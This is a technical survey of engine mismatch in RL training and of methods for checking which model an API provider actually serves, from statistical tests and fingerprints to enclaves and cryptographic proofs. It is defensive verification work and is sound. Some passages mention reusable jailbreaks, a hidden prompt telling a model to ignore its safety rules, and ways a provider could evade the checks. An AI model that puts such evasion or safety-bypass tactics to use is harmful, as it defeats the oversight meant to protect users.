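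A later version uses one definition of the model for both engines. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compilation and other improvements cut the time for ten training steps of Qwen3 0.6B from 446 to 70 seconds. The developers list numerical agreement between the engines as finished work, but their future tasks include compiler optimisations that preserve this agreement. The two engines' results may therefore not have been bitwise identical in the 70-second run.

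IsoExec, released in August 2026 for the training system SkyRL, covers larger and more varied models. Jiang explains in *IsoExec* that it connects vLLM to the training engine Megatron through an "execution contract", a file that specifies the kernel, number format and order of addition for each operation. Before training starts, software in each engine checks that both have the same contract, installs the specified kernels and rejects any arrangement of GPUs for which the developers have not proved a match.

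The arrangement of GPUs matters because training and inference usually split a model in different ways. IsoExec cuts each long sum into a fixed number of parts and always combines them in the same pairs. With eight parts, it adds part 1 to part 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8, and then combines those four subtotals in pairs. Two GPUs handle four parts each and four GPUs handle two each, but the pairs, and therefore the final total, stay the same.

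Some models also use different algorithms for training and generation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models contain layers called Gated DeltaNet, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with every token. Software normally updates this summary in chunks during training but token by token during generation. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Jiang found that rounding could make their outputs differ by as much as 0.25. The TorchTitan team had solved this by updating the summary token by token in both training and generation, which made training two to three times slower on mathematics and about five times slower for an agent that works in a terminal.

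IsoExec first calculates the summary at the start of each chunk, then processes all the chunks in parallel, working token by token within each one. During generation, it recalculates the summary at the same chunk boundaries. Training one of these layers took 1.43 times as long as with the ordinary method, compared with 4.42 times for the token-by-token method.

Jiang applied IsoExec to four models with up to 35 billion weights and measured its speed on the largest, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The average training step took 25% longer with IsoExec, rising from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds. Jiang claims zero mismatch only for the operations in the contract, and reports that the overall difference in token probabilities was smaller but not zero.

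Exact matching produced no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. This is weak evidence against it, because the ordinary run had not collapsed either, and in the VeXact and Thinking Machines experiments problems began only around step 300. Jiang also cites a case in which they began much sooner, when the AI company Fireworks trained GLM-5.2 with a divergence of about 0.013 between the engines. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20, while a run with matching engines remained stable.

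Xin and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they repeated Qi and colleagues' test with a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion weights in BF16. With ordinary software, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the score on AIME 2024 dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent's kernels used for both training and inference, the divergence stayed at zero through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. The exact version took 18% more time per token. An exact match therefore seems to protect a run that would otherwise fail, but these tests don't show that it improves a stable one.

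### Training in the format that users will get

Even if the training computation exactly matches the one used for rollouts, the deployed model may still differ. A developer who trains in BF16 and then compresses the finished model to 4 bits changes its weights, and some small models compressed this way have refused less than half as many requests as the originals.

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding. The training engine keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses a rounded copy in the forward pass. Suppose the format can store only multiples of 0.1. A weight of 0.26 is rounded to 0.3, and the model uses 0.3 to compute its output. If the training update lowers the weight by 0.02, the engine applies the change to the precise copy, which becomes 0.24 and now rounds to 0.2. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny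 change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The engine therefore calculates the gradient as if rounding left the weight unchanged.

DeepSeek used this method for DeepSeek-V4 during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The expert weights take up much of the memory in this mixture-of-experts model, so the engineers stored them in FP4. They also used FP4 in part of the attention calculation that selects which earlier tokens to read. During training, the software rounds each expert weight to FP4 and then converts it to FP8 for the arithmetic. This conversion adds no further error, because FP8 has a wider range and the engineers checked that it could represent all the rounded weights exactly.

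DeepSeek uses real FP4 weights instead of simulated ones for reinforcement learning rollouts. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes the model's behaviour during sampling fully consistent with its online service. The rewards are therefore based on answers from the same weights that will serve users, and a safety test can use those weights too.

This removes the gap caused by later compression, but only for DeepSeek's own format. Another company that serves the model could compress it further, use a different chat template or change the sampling settings. The model may also have adapted to FP4 when doing mathematics and programming but not when refusing requests, so developers still need to test refusals in the final format.

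### Does determinism make a model safer?

Determinism makes faults repeatable but doesn't remove them. Ollama's extra start token would still lower a model's score even if every kernel were batch-invariant, and the model would still make ordinary mistakes. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three levels of server load. With ordinary SGLang, the load alone changed the final answer to 33 problems. In deterministic mode, the text was identical at all three loads, but the model solved 93.6% of the problems, compared with 93.7% to 94.0% in ordinary mode.

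Batch-invariant kernels also eliminated the refusal flips in Kadadekar's test. But a borderline request then gets the same decision every time, and that decision may be to comply. If so, an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works under greedy decoding can reuse it reliably.

Determinism also lets the developer repeat a failure, which makes it much easier to repair. Anthropic's engineers could not reliably do this with their intermittent compiler fault. Thinking Machines adds that when small differences are normal, engineers are tempted to loosen a failing test instead of looking for the cause. Determinism also simplifies paired tests, because if two runs of the same configuration always agree, any difference in results between two configurations must come from the change the developer made.

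However, Detent's outputs match only while the model, hardware, software and settings stay the same, and the settings suit a particular kind of traffic. On long documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long per token with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents. An operator whose traffic changes therefore has a good reason to retune the system, but the retuned version may produce different text from the one the developer tested.

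Some number formats can also make a result depend on the other requests in the batch. A common way of using FP8 sets one scale for all the intermediate values in a batch, based on the largest value. If one user's request contains an unusually large value, the scale changes and everyone's values round differently. Xin and colleagues say that batch-invariant FP8 needs either a separate scale for each token or scales fixed in advance.

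A more basic objection is that one repeatable answer is weak evidence of what else a model might do. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that safety tests with greedy decoding create an illusion of robustness. If the greedy answer is a refusal, the test detects no risk, even if 1% of sampled answers are harmful, which gives a user who tries 16 times about a 15% chance of getting at least one.

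The calculation is correct, but it counts against greedy decoding rather than batch-invariant kernels, which also work with random sampling. SGLang's deterministic mode adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a distribution that gives each token exactly its usual probability, and they come from a seed, a starting number that the user can set. A tester can therefore sample hundreds of answers to one request by changing the seed, and later reproduce any of them by reusing its seed.

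Developers still need to check that the seeds work. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The answers stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and some audits. For most other purposes, they think either the probabilities of different answers or the meaning and safety of the answers need to stay the same. That is enough for a claim about a failure rate, but measuring the rate requires repeated sampling, even with deterministic arithmetic. Larsen estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

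## How can an outsider check which model is being served?

A customer who rents a model over the internet controls neither the weights nor the software, so they cannot make the served model match the tested one. They usually receive only text. A provider may save money by serving a quantized or smaller model under the original's name, or may change a model's behaviour by mistake, as several vendors of Kimi K2 did. To find such changes, an outsider has to compare the provider's answers with those of a reference implementation. How small a difference they can detect depends mostly on what the provider reveals: text alone, token probabilities, the random seed used for sampling, or numbers from inside the network.

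### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer is weak evidence of which model is being served, because a model that samples at random can answer the same prompt in many ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore used a two-sample test. The checker collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from the reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

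Their preferred version counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. Let s(P, P) be the average share of matching positions between two reference answers, s(Q, Q) the share between two of the provider's answers, and s(P, Q) the share between one of each. The distance between the two systems is

D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q)

Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and D is about zero. If they are 20%, 22% and 19.5%, D is 0.03. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the checker can shuffle all the answers into two random sets many times, recalculating D each time. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level.

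In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, but few customers would object to that change.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, with each endpoint serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's published weights in either FP32 or FP16. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1. On one task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from the reference, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints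 all passed, but the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.

A failed test shows that an endpoint differs from the reference, not that it is worse. Across pairs of systems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their programming scores.

The reference can also be the developer's own service, so the test works for models with secret weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on three "shadow APIs", which resell access to other companies' models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test would not have proved a reseller faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

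### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt several times, so a dishonest provider could recognise the repetition and send those requests to the correct model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt once and using questions real users have asked.

For each prompt, the checker also generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model. The local copy then scores every answer, including the provider's, by how far down its list of likely next tokens each token in the answer appears. An answer made only of first choices scores 0, and one made only of second choices scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the provider's answer scores higher than 70 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.70.

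If the provider runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A damaged model that often picks unlikely words would produce too many ranks near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly sends some requests to a quantized version of the model. The table gives the chance of detecting this with 100 requests, averaged over every share of requests sent to the quantized version, from 0% to 100%.

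| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.2% | 21.4% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 62.5% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6% | 50.0% | 4.9% | 9.0% |

Both tests raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, so they were almost useless for detecting the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Its average detection rate was at least 85.8% for each of the six combinations of model and prompt.

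On real services, the rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials when the provider was Nebius and 99% when it was Novita. As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on a different type of GPU, and the test flagged it in 9% of trials. They also found that formatting can easily mislead a test that compares text position by position. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged it every time. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

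### Honest providers also differ

An honest provider may use a different default temperature, a repetition penalty or its own system prompt. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair test must accept all such legitimate configurations, not just one reference. They assembled 16 to 19 configurations for each test setting and required every method to accept them all. Under this rule, and given 200 requests, neither the MMD test nor the rank test ever detected a provider that sent 10% of its requests to another model. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, but the result shows that a checker can lose much of its sensitivity by tolerating honest variation.

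Their own method uses the surprisal of each token, −ln p, where p is the token's probability under the claimed model. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Each answer gets the score

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Suppose the claimed model would typically produce a total of 60 for an answer, with a standard deviation of 8. If the actual total is 90, the answer's score, z, is 3.75. Because a higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising, the checker first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Changing the claimed model's settings mostly shifts all the scores together, whereas a substitute model leaves a few answers that are improbable at any temperature. In one test setting, configurations of the claimed model rarely produced more than seven such answers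 out of 200, so eight were enough to flag a provider.

The test flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release was served from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it handled a quarter of the requests. The test also almost never flagged three Qwen endpoints that openly used FP4 weights, perhaps partly because the list of legitimate configurations included 4-bit versions. A test that accepts 4-bit weights can catch a swapped model but miss a quantized one that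 no longer refuses many of the requests the original would refuse.

### Cheaper checks for changes over time

A customer who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its current answers with its earlier ones, without a reference model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with prompts for which the two most probable first output tokens are almost equally likely.

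Suppose the logits of the two most likely tokens differ by 0.01. At temperature 1, the model picks the first token 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. If a small change to the weights reverses the gap, these figures swap, but detecting the swap would take an enormous number of requests. At temperature 0.01, the figures are 73% and 27%, so a swap is easy to detect. But if one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature makes the model pick it every time, and a small change to the weights has no visible effect.

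To find suitable prompts, the checker sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services Chauvin and colleagues tried. Later checks repeat only these prompts and read one token from each answer. In controlled tests, the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method of similar accuracy. The researchers also tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

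The method doesn't show why a service changed. A new type of GPU might also trigger an alarm, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. If the provider was already serving the wrong model at the first check, later checks will find nothing unusual.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) also uses single tokens, but to identify the model. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each tends to pick particular numbers when asked for a random one. An outsider can compare these tendencies across many models to check which family a model belongs to and whether it is the one the provider claims.

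### When the provider reports probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens along with the text. In the "Paris" example, suppose the reference model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and the served model gives it 68%. A checker who saw only the chosen words would need about 4,200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the provider reports the probabilities, one answer is enough to show the difference, but the checker still has to decide whether rounding could have caused it.

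Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public endpoints provide these figures. A dishonest provider could also generate text with a cheap model, then report the probabilities that the correct model assigns to that text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines checks on logits with verifiable computation, in which the provider must prove what it calculated.

A checker who has the original model's weights can calculate the probability p it gives each token in an answer, without the provider's help. The average of −ln p over all the tokens is called the cross-entropy, and it is usually higher if a quantized model wrote the answer. But Karvonen and colleagues found that lowering the temperature easily defeats this check, because it makes the chosen tokens more probable and so offsets the slight drop caused by quantization. When the researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model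 until its cross-entropy matched the original's, detection based on it fell almost to chance.

### Replaying the random choices

Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, closes this loophole by using the random seed. The name stands for "token divergence from reference". Engines such as vLLM sample in the same way as SGLang's deterministic mode, by adding random noise to each token's logit ℓ_i and picking the highest total. The noise g_i comes from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, and the temperature T scales it:

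z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

A provider and a checker with the same seed add the same noise, so they should choose the same token unless their logits differ.

The checker runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. This needs only one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the checker works out which token it would have chosen itself and calculates

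score = z(checker's token) − z(provider's token)

The table gives an example with three tokens at temperature 1.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | −3.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 | 5.2 |

The checker expects B. If the provider chose A, the score is only 0.1, which a slightly different order of addition could explain. If the provider chose C, its logits would have to differ by 5.2 in total, far more than rounding normally causes. The seed leaves the provider much less room to deviate, because without it A would look like a normal choice, since the model picks it about 52% of the time.

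If the checker's top-p or top-k setting excludes the provider's token, the score would be infinite, so the checker caps all scores. It averages them over a batch of tokens, because one token is rarely enough evidence. To set the threshold, the checker first runs configurations it considers honest, perhaps on several types of GPU, and measures their batch averages. A threshold that only 1% of honest batches exceed gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

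Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, using vLLM in BF16 on Nvidia H200 GPUs as the reference. The table shows how often the provider's token exactly matched the checker's.

| Provider's configuration | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
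| FP8 KV cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The reported honest rate of over 98% holds for the two smaller models but not for every honest run of the largest. Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because one token often has nearly all the probability. A 4-bit model also produces the expected token more than 90% of the time, so the checker needs many tokens to detect it.

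Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the chance that a batch from a faulty configuration scores higher than one from an honest configuration. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an FP8 cache took up to 10,000 tokens. Detecting 4-bit weights almost perfectly with a false-alarm rate below 1% took about 1,000 tokens.

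An average score can hide a fault that affects only a few tokens, like the one that sometimes dropped Claude's most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not detect it from the average score when the honest runs came from several GPU setups. When they counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A checker should therefore look at both the average score and the most extreme scores.

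Checking with seeds also requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. Greedy decoding avoids this requirement because it adds no noise, so the score is the gap between two logits. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used greedy decoding to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the BF16 reference. Silicon Flow, which advertised FP8, gave answers close to an FP8 version.

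Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of check by using the correct model only for requests at temperature 0.

### Why different GPUs hide small changes

A checker who doesn't know which GPU a provider uses has to accept the rounding differences of every plausible one. Suppose honest runs on one type of GPU give average scores of up to 0.002, and a small fault raises the average to 0.004. A threshold of 0.003 would catch the fault. But if honest runs on another plausible GPU reach 0.005, the threshold has to be higher than that, and the check would miss the fault.

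In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the provider and the checker both used the reference setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold using honest vLLM runs on several GPU setups, the average score could not reliably detect that change with 10,000 tokens. When they also accepted honest runs with Hugging Face software, an FP8 cache became hard to detect too, because the honest Hugging Face run matched the reference less often than the run with an FP8 cache did.

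They don't know whether the model's mixture-of-experts design or the software caused this variation, but the two models without that design were much more stable. The checker also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest choosing a small change that the customer would tolerate, such as an FP8 cache, and flagging any provider whose scores are higher than that change produces. An FP8 cache removed up to 30% of one small model's refusals, so a customer concerned about safety might want a stricter limit.

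### Fingerprints from inside the network

An output token shows only which option was selected, while the network's internal values change slightly with almost any difference in computation. A provider willing to modify its software can send a compressed record of these values, called a fingerprint. The checker can then compare it with one it computes itself.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) creates a fingerprint from the 128 largest values in the network's final layer, recorded once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs small ones much more. The fingerprint encodes the values and their positions in 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the final layer's full output for those 32 tokens.

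The checker recalculates the values and compares first their exponents, which set the scale of floating-point numbers, and then their remaining digits. The provider fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with a different model had at least 125, and runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer had at least 67. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that it separates FP8 from BF16 only by a small margin and that light fine-tuning would be much harder to detect.

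Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses all the values in a layer instead of selecting the largest. If a is the provider's list of several thousand values and â is the checker's, both sides multiply their list by the same random matrix P, which reduces it to a few numbers. The checker then measures the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so two lists that were far apart usually stay far apart. The table compares this method with Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a mix of honest GPU setups. It gives the smallest tested batch that reached an AUC above 0.999.

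| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| FP8 KV cache | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | not designed to check sampling |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not reached with 10,000 tokens | not designed to check sampling |

Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. Detecting an FP8 cache in Llama-3.1-8B with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to send 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on A100 GPUs and the checker used H200s, the figures were 7.25 and 32 bytes.

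Neither kind of fingerprint proves that the claimed model wrote the answer. A provider could have a smaller model write it, run the claimed model over the finished text and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues think this removes most of the incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to run the claimed model. But they note that a model can often read text three to five times as fast as it generates it, so a cheating provider might still save money. They recommend using fingerprints together with Token-DiFR when a customer needs the most assurance.

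### What a passed test leaves open

Most of these methods require the weights, so customers can use them only for open models. For a closed model, an outsider can compare a reseller with the official service or watch for changes over time, but has nothing independent to check the official service against. The model's developer can run Token-DiFR on its own traffic. Doing so might have revealed faults like Anthropic's sooner.

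Passing a test also shows only how the provider handled the requests in that test. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a checker who sent 200 would have had a 20% chance of never reaching a faulty server, assuming each request was routed independently. The sticky routing probably made the true chance higher. A dishonest provider could make detection harder by recognising the checker's account or prompts and using the advertised model only for those requests.

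Even perfect agreement shows only that the provider's model behaves like the reference. If the reference complies with 5% of jailbreaks, a faithful copy will too, and it will still pass the tests in this section. A checker who wants to rely on a published safety result must therefore use the evaluated configuration as the reference, including its number formats, chat template and system prompt.

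## Can a provider prove what it ran?

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can still publicly commit to one configuration without revealing it, and then supply evidence that its answers came from that configuration.

### Committing to a secret model

Commitments usually rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one bit of the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights therefore can't later claim that other weights are the originals.

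An outsider could discover a short hidden system prompt, such as "Answer in at most 100 words", by hashing likely prompts until one matched the published hash. The provider prevents this by adding a long secret random number to the prompt before hashing. A commitment can also cover number formats, chat templates and sampling settings.

A commitment alone doesn't show which model answered a request, because a provider could publish the hash of one model and serve another. In *NanoZK* (2026), an auditor sends a prompt, receives an answer with a proof, and accepts the answer only if the proof is valid for the published commitment. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that the auditor can check it without learning the weights. The provider still sees the prompt.

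### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Enclaves also support attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report identifying the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which derives a signing key from them. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the user, which proves that the report is new. The user then compares the hashes with those of the software they expected.

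A hash is only useful if outsiders know what software it belongs to. Developers can publish source code that always compiles to the same file, so that anyone can rebuild it and check the hash. The weights usually load separately and need their own check. In the service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and settings, and it checks the files against them before letting vLLM load the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that signs a hash of the weights to certify which model produced each output.

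The protection can have little effect on speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with it on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, while systems with standard software settings could lose 30% to 40%. Most of the avoidable loss came from encrypting the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, which added about 12 microseconds to each one. The protection made a simulated generation step with 181 separate commands take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the commands into one. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test security. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attestation itself took about 1.16 seconds for a processor and an H200 GPU.

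Users must trust the chip makers to keep their keys secret, because a leak would make false reports possible. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses to serve Claude.

Attestation can confirm which software the chip loaded, but not that the software calculates correctly. It would probably not have caught Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, because the faulty program was the one the company meant to run. Turning on protected mode can also change the calculation slightly. Asad and Grunseid note that some fast kernels can't run in protected mode and that software can't reliably choose kernels by timing them. A model tested on an ordinary server may therefore round differently on a protected one.

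### Running the request again

If a model's software is deterministic, another machine can repeat a request and compare the answers byte by byte. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built on this idea. The operator signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, a group of verifiers repeats the request inside enclaves, and the answer stands if at least two thirds of them get the same bytes. Otherwise the operator loses some of the money it deposited as a stake.

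The penalty is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If π is the chance of a challenge, G the gain from cheating and S the stake at risk, the expected gain is

(1 − π) × G − π × S

If an operator gains $100 by cheating and loses a $10,000 stake when challenged, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds about 1%. This argument applies to operators that want to save money, but an operator with another reason to change an answer might accept the loss.

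Alves and colleagues ran a set of 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with H100 GPUs, and all 10,000 runs matched. No runs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the team switched on error correction. The deterministic kernels slowed inference by only 1.8%, but each challenge requires complete reruns.

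The system relies on honest verifiers controlling at least two thirds of the stake and on the enclaves being secure. Every verifier must also be able to run the model, so the system suits open weights better than secret ones.

### Auditing a few answers

*IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, accepts rounding differences instead of removing them. The provider commits to a full-precision version of its model. While serving users, it records about 1 kilobyte of information per token on the logits used to choose that token, and sends a commitment to this record with the answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The provider then runs the same tokens through the full-precision model and proves how far the recorded logits were from the new ones.

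The distance is the total variation between the two sets of token probabilities. For Llama 3 70B, it exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in BF16 and 1.7% in FP8. When Llama 3 8B secretly replaced the 70B model, the share rose to 11%. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds the limit for too many of its tokens.

A single audit rarely detects quantization. The test flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of FP8 answers, depending on the model and questions, compared with 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model. The paper therefore proposes running about 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider after four flags in a day. Suppose a provider uses FP8 for 10% of requests and each FP8 answer has a 1% chance of being flagged. The auditor would see an average of three flags a day and at least four on about 35% of days, and so would have a 95% chance of rejecting the provider within a week.

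The estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 answers, but this figure comes from a statistical model because the researchers had only a few thousand answers to test.

Recording the logits reduced throughput by at most 1%, but each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. The prototype produced its evidence in a processor enclave rather than with a cryptographic proof, so auditors must still trust the chip maker.

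### Proving every step

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker or a group of verifiers. It works because checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. For example, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed result C, we can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether C × r equals A × (B × r), which takes only three million multiplications. A wrong result almost always fails this test. Proof systems extend this idea to whole networks and to checkers who don't have the matrices.

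Such proofs work with exact integers, while ordinary inference rounds in ways that depend on the kernel and batch size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts a model into an integer version with every rounding step fixed in advance. For Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU produced a proof for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, and a single processor core checked it in about 19 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens.

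The provider must then serve the integer version, whose most probable token matched the BF16 model's at only 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of their BF16 versions on general knowledge and school mathematics, so most of these differences may be harmless. But those tests don't measure refusals, so a safety result for the BF16 model may not hold for the integer version. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg intends them for open models.

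Anthropic's FlashProve, also released in 2026, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, though, each proof covers only one generated token. Proving times have fallen quickly. Song cites two systems from 2024. One took about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and the other took about 13 minutes for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion.

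### Proving random samples

FlashProve-Next, released in November 2026, is an independent project by Song. It lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point engine and proves only random samples of the work.

The provider first publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and permitted rounding errors. As the engine answers a request, added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. The provider commits to this record before it learns which parts it must prove. Either a hash of the record or a random number that an outsider supplies afterwards determines those parts.

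Each check recalculates one step of the computation from its recorded inputs and tests whether the recorded output falls within the permitted error. If the exact result is 5.01, a correctly run BF16 engine might record 5.00, which would pass, but 5.50 would normally fail. Rounding errors from earlier steps don't accumulate because every check starts from recorded inputs. Other checks recalculate the logits and test whether the engine chose the token according to the committed sampling rule. The proof doesn't reveal the weights or the hidden prompt.

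If a share s of the computation is wrong, k random samples include at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. When s is 10%, 44 samples catch the problem with 99% probability. This is enough for a single attempt, but a provider might make many. Song's strict setting therefore allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service and keeps the total chance of accepting a bad answer below 2^-40, about one in a trillion. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2^-105, and the chance of this happening at least once in 2^64 attempts is at most 2^-41. The system takes 105 samples each from the processing of the input, the computation behind the generated tokens and the choice of those tokens, 315 in total.

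**The default threshold is one half, so the guarantee allows just under half of the computation to be wrong.** It also allows just under half of the generated tokens to break the sampling rule, and both can happen in every answer. A provider can choose a 10% threshold instead, but this requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

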